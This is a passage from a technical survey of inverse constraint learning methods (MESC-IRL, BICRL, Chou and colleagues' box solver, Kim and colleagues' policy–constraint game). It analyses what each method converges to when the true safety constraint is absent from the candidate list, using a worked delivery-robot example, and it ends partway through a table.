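For comparison with hard methods, they convert each penalty w into a number between 0 and 1,

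ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − σ)/σ)),

where σ pools the standard deviations of the rewards in the nominal and learned models. A penalty equal to σ gives 0.5, and a penalty of zero gives 0.27. They call ζ the probability that a feature is constrained, but it measures how large the penalty is relative to the spread of rewards. Ten times as many demonstrations would leave it unchanged if the fitted rewards stayed the same.

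In their experiments, the feature list includes every cell, move and colour that the true constraints concern. The results therefore don't show what the method does when the true constraint is missing, so we have to calculate it.

### The limit for one candidate

Take one candidate with nominal mass p, and suppose the demonstrators violate it in a share q of their runs. A penalty w multiplies the probability of every violating trajectory by e^(−w), after which all the probabilities need rescaling to add up to one. (This charges each run once. MESC-IRL charges for every occurrence, so a path over three blue tiles pays three times. The two agree when a run can violate the candidate only once.) Relative to the nominal model, the average log-likelihood per demonstration changes by

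−qw − log(1 − p + pe^(−w)).

The first term is the cost of making the demonstrated violations less likely, and the second is the benefit of making everything else more likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives

pe^(−w) / (1 − p + pe^(−w)) = q.

The left side is the violation rate that the penalized model predicts, so the best penalty makes the predicted rate equal the observed one. Solving for w gives

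w = log[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))],

and substituting this back gives the gain in fit,

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the KL divergence between two coin flips with heads probabilities q and p. It is positive unless q equals p. If q is larger than p, the formula for w gives a negative value, which would reward violations. Glazier and colleagues define penalties as non-negative, so such a candidate gets no penalty. As q falls to zero, the penalty grows without limit and the gain approaches −log(1 − p), the gain from a hard constraint.

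A few slips have little effect on the soft method. If 1% of deliveries cross the wet floor to the loading bay, it keeps the candidate "no loading bay", which the hard method would eventually drop. The candidate gets a penalty of 3.7 and a gain of 0.31 nats, compared with a gain of 0.36 if no deliveries crossed. If the designer added "never cross the wet floor" to the list and fitted it alone, that constraint would get a penalty of log 99, or about 4.6.

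The same tolerance also keeps candidates that should be dropped. Over N demonstrations, the total gain is N times the KL divergence, so more data strengthens the evidence for a penalty whenever q is even slightly below p. If the nominal model predicts a violation rate of 20% and the demonstrators' rate is 18%, the penalty is only 0.13. But 10,000 demonstrations at the 18% rate are about 370,000 times as likely with the penalty as without it.

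Some algebra shows which candidates benefit. Suppose the demonstrators obey a hard rule that removes nominal mass h, and a share s of the candidate's own mass lies inside the hazard. The demonstrators then violate the candidate at the rate

q = p(1 − s) / (1 − h),

which is below p exactly when s is greater than h. So, if the nominal reward is correct, a lone candidate earns a penalty when the hazard makes up a larger share of it than of the nominal behaviour as a whole. A candidate with no hazard in it earns nothing, because demonstrators who avoid the hazard use the permitted routes more than the nominal model predicts.

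### Both errors at once

Suppose "no central zone" is the delivery robot's only candidate. Its nominal mass is 0.7, and five-sevenths of that lies on the wet floor, compared with half of all nominal behaviour. Rule-abiding demonstrators enter the zone in 40% of deliveries, always on the carpet. The fitted penalty is log 3.5, or 1.25, and the gain is 0.19 nats. Scobee and Sastry's hard method would discard the candidate after the first delivery across the carpet and fall back on the nominal model.

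| Route | Demonstrators | Hard method (no constraint left) | Penalty of 1.25 on the central zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor, then loading bay | 0% | 30% | 17.1% |
| Wet floor only | 0% | 20% | 11.4% |
| Carpet | 40% | 20% | 11.4% |
| Narrow aisle | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Perimeter | 30% | 15% | 30% |

The penalized model matches the total traffic through the central zone but splits it wrongly among the three routes. One penalty scales all three by the same factor, so it cannot separate the carpet from the wet floor. Under the model, 28.6% of deliveries cross the wet floor, although no demonstrator crossed it, and 11.4% use the carpet instead of 40%. The carpet figure is worse than it would be with no constraint. The residual falls from 0.69 nats to 0.50 and stays there.

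These figures describe a robot that imitates the demonstrators' variability. A robot that always takes the highest-reward route would stay out of the central zone entirely. With the perimeter route set to zero, the nominal rewards are 0.69 for the route through the loading bay, 0.29 for the carpet and for the other wet-floor route, and 0 for the narrow aisle. Subtracting 1.25 makes all three routes through the zone negative, so the soft penalty acts as a ban on both the wet floor and the carpet. But if a parcel waiting at the bay added one unit to that route's reward, its net reward would rise from −0.56 to 0.44, and the robot would cross the wet floor on every delivery.

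A penalty learned this way also reflects how carefully people kept a rule, which need not match how much harm a violation does. If demonstrators stray onto the wet floor once in a hundred deliveries, the learned penalty for the true rule is 4.6. If they do so once in a thousand, it is 6.9, though the floor is equally dangerous in both cases. To estimate severity, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, have a person sort demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and say roughly how far apart the groups are. In one test, the penalty is 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one, and the method has to recover both numbers. Each region has its own feature on the method's list, so this experiment also includes the true constraints among the candidates.

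With several candidates, the penalties interact. If each of the robot's three candidates has its own penalty, the one on "no loading bay" grows without limit because nobody violates it, "no central zone" gets 0.69 and "no narrow aisle" gets zero. The fitted model then sends 20% of deliveries along the other wet-floor route and 20% over the carpet. The hard method, which keeps only "no loading bay", gives each 28.6%. The soft fit has a lower residual (0.28 nats against 0.34) and crosses the wet floor less often, but it does this by making the carpet less likely too.

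### A posterior over constraints

Each method so far returns a single answer. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead computes a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the demonstrations. Its method, BICRL (Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning), can learn from imperfect demonstrations and fragments of trajectories. The paper also proposes using the posterior to choose which demonstrations to request next and to plan cautiously where the constraints are uncertain.

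As Liu and colleagues describe it, a BICRL hypothesis consists of a string of zeros and ones, with a one for each state it treats as constrained, and a single penalty size shared by all the constrained states. The prior is uninformative, and the likelihood comes from the causal version of the maximum-entropy model.

There are too many hypotheses to score one by one, since a 9-by-9 grid has 2⁸¹ sets of cells, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, even before penalties are chosen. BICRL therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. The version in Papadimitriou and Brown's later paper gives every feature its own penalty. At each step, it picks a feature at random and either flips that feature's zero-or-one indicator or changes its penalty by a random amount. It accepts the change if the likelihood rises, and if the likelihood falls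 to, say, a third of its previous value, it accepts the change with probability one third.

The user can then take the single most probable hypothesis or average over the whole walk. The average gives each state's probability of being constrained. Unlike ζ, this probability depends on the amount of data.

BICRL tolerates violations because its penalty is finite. A posterior over hard constraints would be as fragile as maximum likelihood, because any constraint with zero likelihood also has zero posterior probability.

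### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior still becomes confined, under certain conditions, to a set of hypotheses he calls the asymptotic carrier. In later terminology, these are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) notes White's result that maximum likelihood minimizes the same divergence in the limit, so the two approaches have the same limit over the same candidates.

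For a finite list, the argument is similar to the one for maximum likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of hypothesis A over hypothesis B by the ratio of their likelihoods. Each demonstration changes the logarithm of that ratio by KL(q ‖ P_B) − KL(q ‖ P_A) on average, where q is now the demonstrators' whole distribution over trajectories. If KL(q ‖ P_A) is the smaller divergence, the odds of A over B grow exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

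Later results cover larger sets of hypotheses. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point, and shows that exponential models, which include soft penalties, meet them under mild assumptions. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models that no finite number of parameters can describe. The posterior again concentrates near the closest points in the support of the prior, which is roughly the region to which the prior gives some probability.

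The theorem also gives the limit for BICRL's shared penalty on the delivery robot's three candidates, if each is treated as a single indicator. Of the eight combinations, "no loading bay" alone has the lowest divergence, 0.336 nats, with a penalty as large as the prior permits. "No loading bay" with "no central zone" is second, at 0.369 nats, if a route that violates both is penalized twice. Its best shared penalty is only 1.17, because a larger one would make the carpet too unlikely. The central zone, which kept a small penalty of its own when penalties were separate, therefore drops out, and the limit is the same as the hard method's.

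The gap is only 0.033 nats per demonstration, but after 500 demonstrations it amounts to odds of about 14 million to one. If the designer correctly suspected a problem in the central zone and gave the pair prior odds of 1,000 to 1, about 210 extra demonstrations would cancel that advantage. The posterior would then settle on a constraint under which two in seven deliveries still cross the wet floor.

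No choice of prior over these candidates can prevent this. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over the whole list. A constraint outside the list has a prior of zero, so its posterior is zero however well it fits the data. The posterior must also sum to one over the list, so the probability goes to the least bad candidate even if every candidate predicts badly. A uniform prior over all 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets of grid cells still gives zero probability to "sign in before entering the ward", because that rule is not a set of cells. A narrow posterior therefore shows only that one hypothesis fits much better than the others on the list, and that hypothesis may still be wrong.

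### When candidates tie

Berk's theorem does not determine how the posterior divides between equally close hypotheses, which may be equally close because they predict the same behaviour. Suppose every route to the loading bay passes a parcel scanner, and the designer adds "do not pass the scanner" to the list. No demonstration in this building can separate the scanner constraint from the loading-bay constraint, so their posterior odds stay at the prior odds. If the penalty is large enough to amount to a ban, imposing both constraints has the same effect as imposing either one. With equal prior probabilities, the three options (the first constraint, the second, or both) each end up with a posterior probability of one-third. Each constraint appears in two of these options, so its posterior probability stays at two-thirds. Averaging over the posterior is more informative here than choosing the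 single most probable hypothesis, because the three are tied and the choice would be arbitrary.

Candidates can also be equally close to the demonstrators' behaviour while predicting different things. For example, the robot's list could instead contain two candidates, "no west side", which covers both wet-floor routes and the narrow aisle, and "no east side", which covers both wet-floor routes and the perimeter. Each has nominal mass 0.65, demonstrators violate each in 30% of deliveries, and the best penalty for each is 1.47, so the two tie. With the penalties fixed at that value, the log-odds between them are 1.47 times the difference between the number of perimeter deliveries and the number of aisle deliveries.

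In the long run the demonstrators use both routes equally often, but the difference in counts follows an unbiased random walk. After 1,000 demonstrations its standard deviation is about 24. In roughly 89% of such datasets, the posterior puts more than 99% of its probability on one of the two candidates, and which one is a matter of chance. Further demonstrations can shift nearly all of that probability to the other candidate. Berk's 1966 paper includes a similar example, in which the posterior never converges to a fixed distribution over the tied hypotheses.

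A continuous range of penalties can break some ties. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, studies models in which many parameter values explain the data equally well. In one example, a worker's unsuccessful career could be explained by a lack of any ability, whatever the circumstances, or by some ability that unfavourable circumstances exactly cancel out. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, but the first needs one parameter to take an exact value and the second needs two. Jin proves that the posterior concentrates on explanations that need fewer parameters to take exact values, or that still fit when those values are slightly off.

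The proof assumes that the model and the true process allow the same outcomes, so it would apply to soft penalties only where demonstrators occasionally break the rule. Under that assumption, a constraint learner with several equally good explanations would come to favour the simplest and most robust one, even if the demonstrators were following a more complicated rule.

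## What methods that explain every avoided shortcut converge to

The method that Chou and colleagues used to draw boxes around unsafe regions assumes that the demonstrator takes the most efficient safe route. Any more efficient route must therefore break the unknown rule somewhere, and the learned constraint has to account for all of these avoided shortcuts at once. When the true constraint is missing from the candidate set, this requirement can force the learner to mark harmless places as unsafe, or leave it with no answer. A likelihood method can instead leave half of a hazard unmarked and still finish normally, because each constraint it adds only has to improve the fit.

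### Finding shortcuts and explaining them

The idea first appeared in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, which divided space into cells and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The method requires the cost of every trajectory, a model of how the system moves, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal. For each demonstration, it generates lower-cost trajectories that have the same start and goal and obey the system's dynamics and control limits. It finds them by hit-and-run sampling, which starts from one such trajectory and repeatedly moves a random distance in a random direction, staying within the set of such trajectories.

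Chou and colleagues replaced the cells with a region described by parameters θ, such as the coordinates of a box's sides. A solver looks for values of θ that meet two conditions:

- Every state on every demonstration lies outside the region.
- At least one state on every shortcut lies inside it.

The second condition doesn't identify which state in a shortcut is unsafe. If a shortcut has ten states, any of them could explain why it was avoided, except those that a demonstration has already shown to be safe. If only one state remains, it must be unsafe. Where costs add up along a path, the learner can also sample short detours between two points on a demonstration, which leaves fewer states to choose from.

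All of this depends on the demonstrator being close to optimal. If demonstrations may cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best safe route, the learner can count a trajectory as an avoided shortcut only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. The maximum-entropy demonstrators of the earlier sections don't fit this assumption well. In the delivery example, they take the perimeter 30% of the time although the carpet is better. A learner that treated a perimeter delivery as optimal would count the carpet as a shortcut and conclude that it was unsafe.

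Suppose instead that the robot's demonstrators always choose the best permitted route, the carpet. Its nominal reward is 0.29, the same as for the route that crosses only the wet floor. Only the route through the loading bay has a higher reward, at 0.69. The solver must therefore forbid the bay route without forbidding the carpet. Two of the eight combinations of candidates do this: "no loading bay" alone, and "no loading bay" with "no narrow aisle".

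Chou and colleagues call a state certainly unsafe if every consistent constraint forbids it, and certainly safe if every one permits it. The remaining states are unsure, a label that a cautious planner can use. To check a state, the solver adds the opposite assumption to the program and checks whether any solution remains. The labels for the delivery robot are as follows.

| Place | In fact | Label |
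|---|---|---|
| Loading bay | Safe | Certainly unsafe |
| Second route across the wet floor | Unsafe | Certainly safe |
| Carpet | Safe | Certainly safe |
| Narrow aisle | Safe | Unsure |
| Perimeter | Safe | Certainly safe |

Two of the five labels are wrong, and both contain the word "certainly". The label for the aisle is more sensible than the answer from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood method, which, given only carpet deliveries, would forbid the aisle because nobody took it. Here, the aisle's absence from the deliveries does not show that it is forbidden, because an optimal demonstrator would avoid a worse route anyway.

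Now suppose a new cart slightly raises the cost of the carpet route, so that the second wet-floor route also has a lower cost than the carpet, and the demonstrators still take the carpet. No combination of candidates forbids both shortcuts and permits the carpet, so the program has no solution. This prompts the designer to add a box or another candidate, or to allow exceptions.

When exceptions are allowed, the solver minimizes the number of unexplained shortcuts but still cannot forbid any demonstrated state. It again returns "no loading bay" and leaves the second wet-floor route open. This version resembles likelihood selection, except that it counts sampled shortcuts instead of summing nominal mass.

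### When the labels can be trusted

Chou and colleagues prove that the labels are correct if the family of regions contains the true one. The true region contains no state from any demonstration and at least one state from every shortcut, so it is always among the consistent regions. When all the consistent regions agree on whether a state is forbidden, they must therefore be right. With few demonstrations, the solver may label very few states, but those labels are still correct.

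Their second theorem extends this to families with more boxes than necessary. The spare boxes can be empty, so the true region is still among the answers. A designer who knows that ten boxes are enough can therefore use ten and keep the guarantee. But spare boxes also allow more answers, so fewer states get the same label from all of them and more are marked unsure. The designer can't learn how many boxes are enough from data alone, because part of the hazard may never have influenced any demonstration.

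The third theorem covers families with too few boxes. When the designer doesn't know how many are needed, the method starts with one and adds more until the program has a solution. The number it reaches may be smaller than the true number, and then neither kind of label is guaranteed to be correct. The proof is a counterexample with a single box, in which the demonstrations show that two points are unsafe, at the lower left and upper right of the hazard. Any box that contains both points also contains the rectangle between them, which includes some safe ground, so the solver labels that ground certainly unsafe.

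The solver can also make the opposite mistake and label a real hazard certainly safe. Suppose the hazards on a small grid are the cells (1,1), (3,3) and (5,1), and the solver has inferred from avoided shortcuts that the first two are unsafe. A single box containing both must cover the nine cells from (1,1) to (3,3), seven of which are safe. To include (5,1) as well, it would have to cover (4,2). If a demonstration has passed through (4,2), no consistent box includes (5,1), so the solver labels that cell certainly safe.

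The theorem also guarantees that every box touches the true unsafe region. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one of N boxes misses the true region. Then the other N − 1 boxes would still solve the program without it. But the method added the last box only because N − 1 boxes could not solve the program.

This argument has a gap, because a shortcut counts as explained if any of its states lies in a box, even a safe state that no demonstration happened to visit. A box that misses the hazard can therefore be the only one that explains some shortcut, and the program then fails without it. For example, a box around the loading bay explains the bay route without touching the wet floor. The claim holds only if we also assume that a box away from the hazard is never the only one that explains a shortcut. Sampling short detours makes this assumption more likely to hold, because they have fewer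 safe states, but does not ensure it.

A coarse recording can cause a similar mistake even when the family is right. A continuous path may cross a thin hazard between two recorded moments, and the solver must then mark one of the recorded states as unsafe, although all of them are safe. Chou and colleagues show that every state wrongly labelled certainly unsafe lies within a distance D of the hazard, where D is the largest distance between any two points on a sampled unsafe stretch.

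Even unlimited data may not show that a hazard's interior is unsafe. If the system moves at most a distance Δx in one step, any shortcut that enters the hazard from outside has at least one state in its outer shell, the part of the hazard within Δx of its edge. Marking only this shell as unsafe therefore explains every such shortcut. We can be certain that the interior is unsafe only if every region in the family that contains the shell and permits the demonstrations also contains the interior. This is true for a single box but not for a grid in which each cell has its own label.

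### Growing the family

The U-shape experiment by Chou and colleagues illustrates the third theorem. The method mislabelled some safe ground while two boxes were enough to explain every avoided shortcut, and the error disappeared when the third demonstration required a third box. Less of the U was then labelled, because three boxes can explain the shortcuts in more ways than two can. Some of the U would have stayed unlabelled no matter how many demonstrations they added.

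The six demonstrations were chosen to be informative. With 35 random start and goal pairs, the labelled part of the U grew more slowly because many paths never came near the U, but the labels were about as accurate.

The diagonal bar always needs more boxes than the method has, so the third theorem's warning applied at every stage. Yet the number of boxes rose from 3 to 5 to 6 over the first three demonstrations and stayed at 6 after the fourth, and the recovered region came close to the true bar. More data would narrow the gap further. A neural network trained on the same trajectories did about as well on the bar, although it had misjudged some corners of the U.

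So a growing family can approach a constraint that none of its members expresses, if that constraint is a region in the same space as the boxes. A rule to sign in before entering a ward is not such a region, so the solver would keep adding boxes to explain the avoided shortcuts until the demonstrations left no room for more.

### Using less than a full set of shortcuts

Shortcuts are hard to sample for systems with complicated dynamics, and few people can give near-optimal demonstrations. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) requires only that small changes to a demonstration would not improve it. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for a local optimum under constraints. Under these conditions, wherever bending the path slightly would lower its cost, the path must touch the edge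 of a constraint that prevents the bend. The solver looks for a region with edges in those places, oriented to block the bends.

For imperfect demonstrations, Chou and colleagues allow violations of the conditions and minimise their total size. If the family lacks the true constraint, the method selects the region with the smallest total violation. This region need not be the best-fitting candidate in KL divergence, because the method measures how steeply the cost changes as the path changes, not how probable the path is.

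In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches for systems whose dynamics are also unknown. They first fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. If the designer knows the form of the constraint, a solver then uses the KKT conditions to find the missing number. For a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep its position above −3.0, the solver recovered −2.98 from one demonstration. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, it recovered −2.05. Zhang and colleagues analyse how errors in the dynamics model shift the answer, but they don't consider a designer who supplies the wrong form.

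If the constraint's form is unknown, a neural network scores how unsafe each state and action is. The method perturbs the demonstrator's controls, simulates the next 24 steps, and keeps the perturbed runs that earn more than the demonstrated one, including an estimate of the reward after those steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a run must break the true constraint somewhere, provided that the demonstrator is globally optimal and that the dynamics model and the estimate are exact. The proof does not depend on the network, so the result holds even if the network cannot represent the constraint.

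The network still has to learn where on the run the violation occurred. Training raises its average score over the whole run, whereas Chou's solver requires only one state to be unsafe. In five simulated robot tasks, 75% to 100% of the states on the retained runs were truly unsafe, so averaging made little difference. Averaging would do more harm if the rule concerned the order of events, because training would still have to raise the scores of some states even though no single state need be unsafe. These tasks did not test that, since each true constraint depended on a speed, angle or position in the network's inputs.

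In one of their ablations, a network trained only on the higher-earning runs rejected every transition in the test data for all five tasks, although the true constraints permitted between 26% and 77% of them. A network trained with only the KKT terms accepted too many transitions in four of the five tasks. With both, the acceptance rate was off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for the runs alone and 23 for the KKT terms alone. So even a flexible network forbids far too much when it learns from evidence about shortcuts, unless something else keeps the demonstrated behaviour permitted.

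### Separating the learner from the expert

Kim and colleagues drop the requirement to explain every shortcut, so their method always returns an answer. They set up a game between a policy and a constraint. Write J(π, c) for the total cost that policy π is expected to incur under constraint c in a run of T steps, where c gives each state-action pair a cost between −1 and 1. Each round has two steps:

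1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while costing no more than the expert under the current constraint.
2. From the class of possible constraints, pick the one under which the policies trained so far cost the most compared with the expert.

This resembles looking for shortcuts, because a policy that gets more reward than the expert has probably done something the expert avoided. The new constraint penalises that behaviour, the next policy gets more reward than the expert in another way, and the process repeats.

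In symbols, their safety guarantee is that at least one of the trained policies satisfies

J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) ≤ ε̄T,

where c\* is the true constraint, π_E is the expert's policy, and ε̄ measures how much worse the choices in step 2 were, on average, than the best single choice in hindsight. Suitable algorithms drive ε̄ towards zero as the rounds continue.

The proof first shows that, averaged over the rounds, the policies exceed the expert's cost by at most ε̄T under every constraint in the class. It then applies this to c\*, which is the only step that requires c\* to be in the class. Without that assumption, we can still apply the result to the closest constraint in the class, c̃. Let η be the largest difference between c\* and c̃ on any state-action pair. For any policy,

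J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) = [J(π, c̃) − J(π_E, c̃)] + [J(π, c\* − c̃) − J(π_E, c\* − c̃)].

The first bracket is at most ε̄T on average. The second is at most 2ηT, since each of its two terms lies between −ηT and ηT. So at least one trained policy satisfies

J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) ≤ ε̄T + 2ηT.

More training shrinks the first term but does not change the second. The policy is safe only up to the distance between the true constraint and the class.

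The delivery robot example shows how large this error can be. This method doesn't require optimal experts, so we can use the original demonstrators, who take the carpet in 40% of deliveries and the aisle and perimeter in 30% each. Let every candidate assign 1 to a delivery that violates it and 0 to any other, and let the class contain the three candidates and their mixtures. In the limit, the trained policies on average never use the loading bay, enter the central zone in at most 40% of deliveries, and take the narrow aisle in at most 30%.

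No constraint in the class distinguishes the carpet from the second wet-floor route. If that route has even a slightly higher reward than the carpet, the robot maximizes its reward by using its whole 40% allowance to cross the wet floor in 40% of its deliveries. The experts never cross it, yet the robot is no worse than they are under any constraint in the class.

The second bracket predicts this. If c̃ is "no central zone", it differs from the true rule only on the carpet, so the bracket equals the experts' use of the carpet minus the robot's, which is at most 0.4. The cruder bound 2ηT is uninformative here. Even the closest mixture of candidates differs from the true rule by 0.5 on some route, so the bound is 1, which no probability can exceed.

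### More tasks

Kim and colleagues designed the method for several tasks that have different rewards but share a constraint. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten possible goals. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for it, and the method had to infer where the walls were. With data from one goal, the method learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze.

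They also prove that the learned constraint carries over to new tasks from the same distribution, with an extra error of 3εT, where ε shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. If the true constraint is not in the class, the bound again includes a 2ηT term, which more training tasks do not remove.

Additional tasks can make matters worse, because the multi-task version first discards every constraint under which the experts' average cost is above zero in any training task. The delivery experts violate both "no central zone" and "no narrow aisle", so only "no loading bay" remains. A robot that slightly prefers the second wet-floor route to the carpet would then use it for every delivery instead of 40% of them. A designer could prevent this by subtracting an allowance from each cost, so that, for instance, entering the central zone in 40% of deliveries counted as zero.

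Kim and colleagues also compared their single-task method with a version of Chou's on two tasks where the class contained the true constraint. After ten rounds, the error in the learned position limit was 0.000 for their method and 0.311 for the version of Chou's. For a speed limit, the errors were 0.006 and 0.246. The runs were more than 1,000 steps long, too long for hit-and-run sampling, so the version of Chou's method searched for shortcuts with reinforcement learning and used regression instead of the exact solver. The result favours repeating the search for shortcuts as the constraint improves, but it is weak evidence about Chou's original method, whose guarantees depend on the exact solver.

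### What a flexible class recovers

With a class flexible enough to express any set of states, η would be zero. Even then, a single exact round recovers the larger of the two unsafe sets that Qadri and colleagues described, the states from which failure is inevitable. This follows from how the best classifier separates two sets of visits. It scores each state by

log(learner's visits / expert's visits).

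Before it has learned any constraint, a learner that explores randomly visits every state. The expert visits every state except those from which failure is unavoidable. The score is therefore infinite on those states and finite everywhere else. The proof assumes that the expert covers all the safe states, which is more plausible when the data come from many tasks.

A list of only failure regions can therefore lack the constraint this method looks for. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s, so whether it will inevitably hit a wall ahead depends on its speed as well as its position. A list of keep-out zones may include the wall, but none of its zones depends on speed. A 10-metre zone would forbid parking near the wall, yet allow a car 11 metres away to drive towards it at 20 m/s, when a crash is already certain.

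Kim and colleagues' guarantee still holds here, because the wall is on the list and a policy that plans ahead to avoid hitting it will brake in time. The problem arises when someone takes the learned constraint to show where the dangers are, or uses it to check one state at a time without planning ahead.

Qadri and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle while random disturbances pushed it. They used about 200 demonstrations from an agile version of the car and the same number from a sluggish one, and separately computed the region where a collision was inevitable for each. The learned regions resembled the computed ones. The agile car's region was almost the same as the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was clearly larger. Earlier experiments often used agile robots, which may be why the difference between the learned region and the obstacle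 went unnoticed.

An agile car that uses the sluggish car's constraint will be too cautious. Using the agile car's constraint on the sluggish car does little harm, provided that the sluggish car's planner accounts for its own braking and steering. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several machines and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids, which should approximate the obstacle, but they leave this to future work.

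The classifier also cannot distinguish states the expert avoided for safety from states it avoided for other reasons. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a variant of the method to train a safety filter, which corrects a robot's commands only when they would lead to danger. The variant compares the expert with a reference controller that pursues the task but ignores safety. If the expert departs from that controller for another reason, such as habit or comfort, the filtered controller will visit safe states that the expert never did, and the method will learn those states as part of the constraint.

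## How innocent candidates come to be selected

Constraint learning algorithms infer constraints from behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations. But behaviour can be missing for reasons other than a prohibition. For example, a demonstrator who avoids a patch of floor out of habit leaves the same record as one who avoids it because of a rule. Some of these other reasons persist no matter how many demonstrations the designer collects.

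In an environment E, a constraint C forbids a set of trajectories F(C), and the true constraint C\* forbids a set F(C\*). C is spurious in E if F(C) contains at least one trajectory that F(C\*) does not. The nominal mass of these extra trajectories measures how much permitted behaviour C rules out. Whether a constraint is spurious can change with the environment. For example, "no loading bay" would become spurious if someone opened a dry corridor to the bay.

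### Too few demonstrations

With a small dataset, the demonstrators may not have used a permitted route, just by chance. The stopping threshold limits how often this leads to an error. Suppose a candidate forbids only permitted routes, the learner has not yet forbidden anything permitted, and the demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model under the true rule. They then take those routes at least as often as the learner predicts, because the learner still assigns some probability to the hazard. With a threshold of t nats, the learner accepts the candidate only if the probability p it predicts for those routes satisfies −log(1 − p) > t. The probability that N demonstrations all avoid the routes is at most (1 − p)^N, which is less than e^(−tN).

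For a threshold of 0.1, this limit is 37% after 10 demonstrations and 0.7% after 50. For a threshold of 0.01, it is still 61% after 50. Errors are more likely with a longer list of candidates. With 20 such candidates, 50 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the chance of at least one mistake is up to 13%. More data of the same kind quickly eliminates this source of error.

In their grid-world experiments, Scobee and Sastry varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, drew 10 independent sets of demonstrations for each combination, and measured the share of selected constraints that were false. This share was higher with lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned model matched the data very closely even though a high share of its constraints were false, so a close fit did not indicate that the constraints were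 right.

Chance errors tend to occur next to the demonstrated routes, because the nominal model predicts the most unobserved traffic there. Shah and colleagues note that forbidding an unvisited tile on a good route raises the likelihood a lot, while forbidding a remote one hardly changes it. McPherson and colleagues saw an error of this kind in a grid world where each move had a 10% chance of slipping in a random direction. With 100 simulated demonstrations, their algorithm's first three selections raised the likelihood steeply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth selection was still a true constraint, but the sixth was a permitted state on the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered. The algorithm selected it instead of the true constraints outside that area.

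Shah and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2 on a 5-by-5 grid. False positives were most common with a single demonstration, then fell and levelled off as demonstrations were added. The threshold of 2 gave the fewest, but that result is less impressive than it sounds, because a gain of 2 nats requires a tile that more than 86% of the predicted trajectories cross. Few tiles on an open grid are crossed that often, and an algorithm that selects almost nothing will have few false positives. Shah and colleagues also warn that a high threshold misses real constraints. When they kept the dataset at 20 demonstrations and enlarged the grid from 25 tiles to 100, the false-positive rate rose slightly, as expected, because the same number of demonstrations covers a smaller share of a larger grid.

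MESC-IRL, which learns soft penalties, had somewhat fewer false positives than the best version of the older method when demonstrations were scarce, and about as many when they were plentiful. Glazier and colleagues tested it on Scobee and Sastry's grid with hard constraints, using 10 independent sets of up to 100 demonstrations. They counted a feature as constrained if its score ζ was at least 0.6, which requires a penalty of at least about 1.4 times the pooled standard deviation of the rewards.

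MESC-IRL was also tested on soft constraints in random grids where 10% of actions failed. A false positive was counted only if an unconstrained feature's score exceeded its true value by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2, there were almost no false positives. But a feature with no penalty already scores 0.27, so spurious penalties smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations were not counted. The result shows that large spurious penalties were rare, but not how many small ones there were.

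In all of these grid worlds, the candidate set included the true constraints, so the results show the mistakes a learner makes when that set is complete.

### Habits, tastes and limited skill

Suppose the delivery demonstrators dislike the narrow aisle and never use it, although it is allowed. The nominal reward has no term for this dislike. They take the carpet in 57% of deliveries and the perimeter in 43%, the nominal ratio of 4 to 3. Before selection, the residual is log(1/0.35), or 1.05 nats. The algorithm soon discards "no central zone", because demonstrators often cross the carpet, and selects "no loading bay", which reduces the residual to 0.69 nats.

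The learned model now predicts that 21% of deliveries will use the aisle, but none do. Adding "no narrow aisle" gains another 0.24 nats, more than twice the threshold, and reduces the residual to 0.45. With 20 deliveries, the data are 124 times as likely under the two constraints as under "no loading bay" alone. The false explanation makes the fit better, and it would also improve predictions of these demonstrators' future deliveries, since they will go on avoiding the aisle. (It also shifts some of the predicted traffic onto the wet floor.)

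A complete list would not prevent this mistake. If the designer added "never cross the wet floor", the algorithm would select it first and reduce the residual to 0.36 nats. It would then select the spurious constraint "no narrow aisle", which would gain the remaining 0.36 nats and leave a residual of zero.

Whether more data helps depends on whether the demonstrators ever make an exception. The table compares several kinds of demonstrator. Its last column gives the penalty a soft method would learn for the aisle if the designer first imposed "no loading bay" and then fitted the method.

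| Demonstrators | Aisle share | Survives 10 | Survives 100 | Survives 1,000 | Long-run soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
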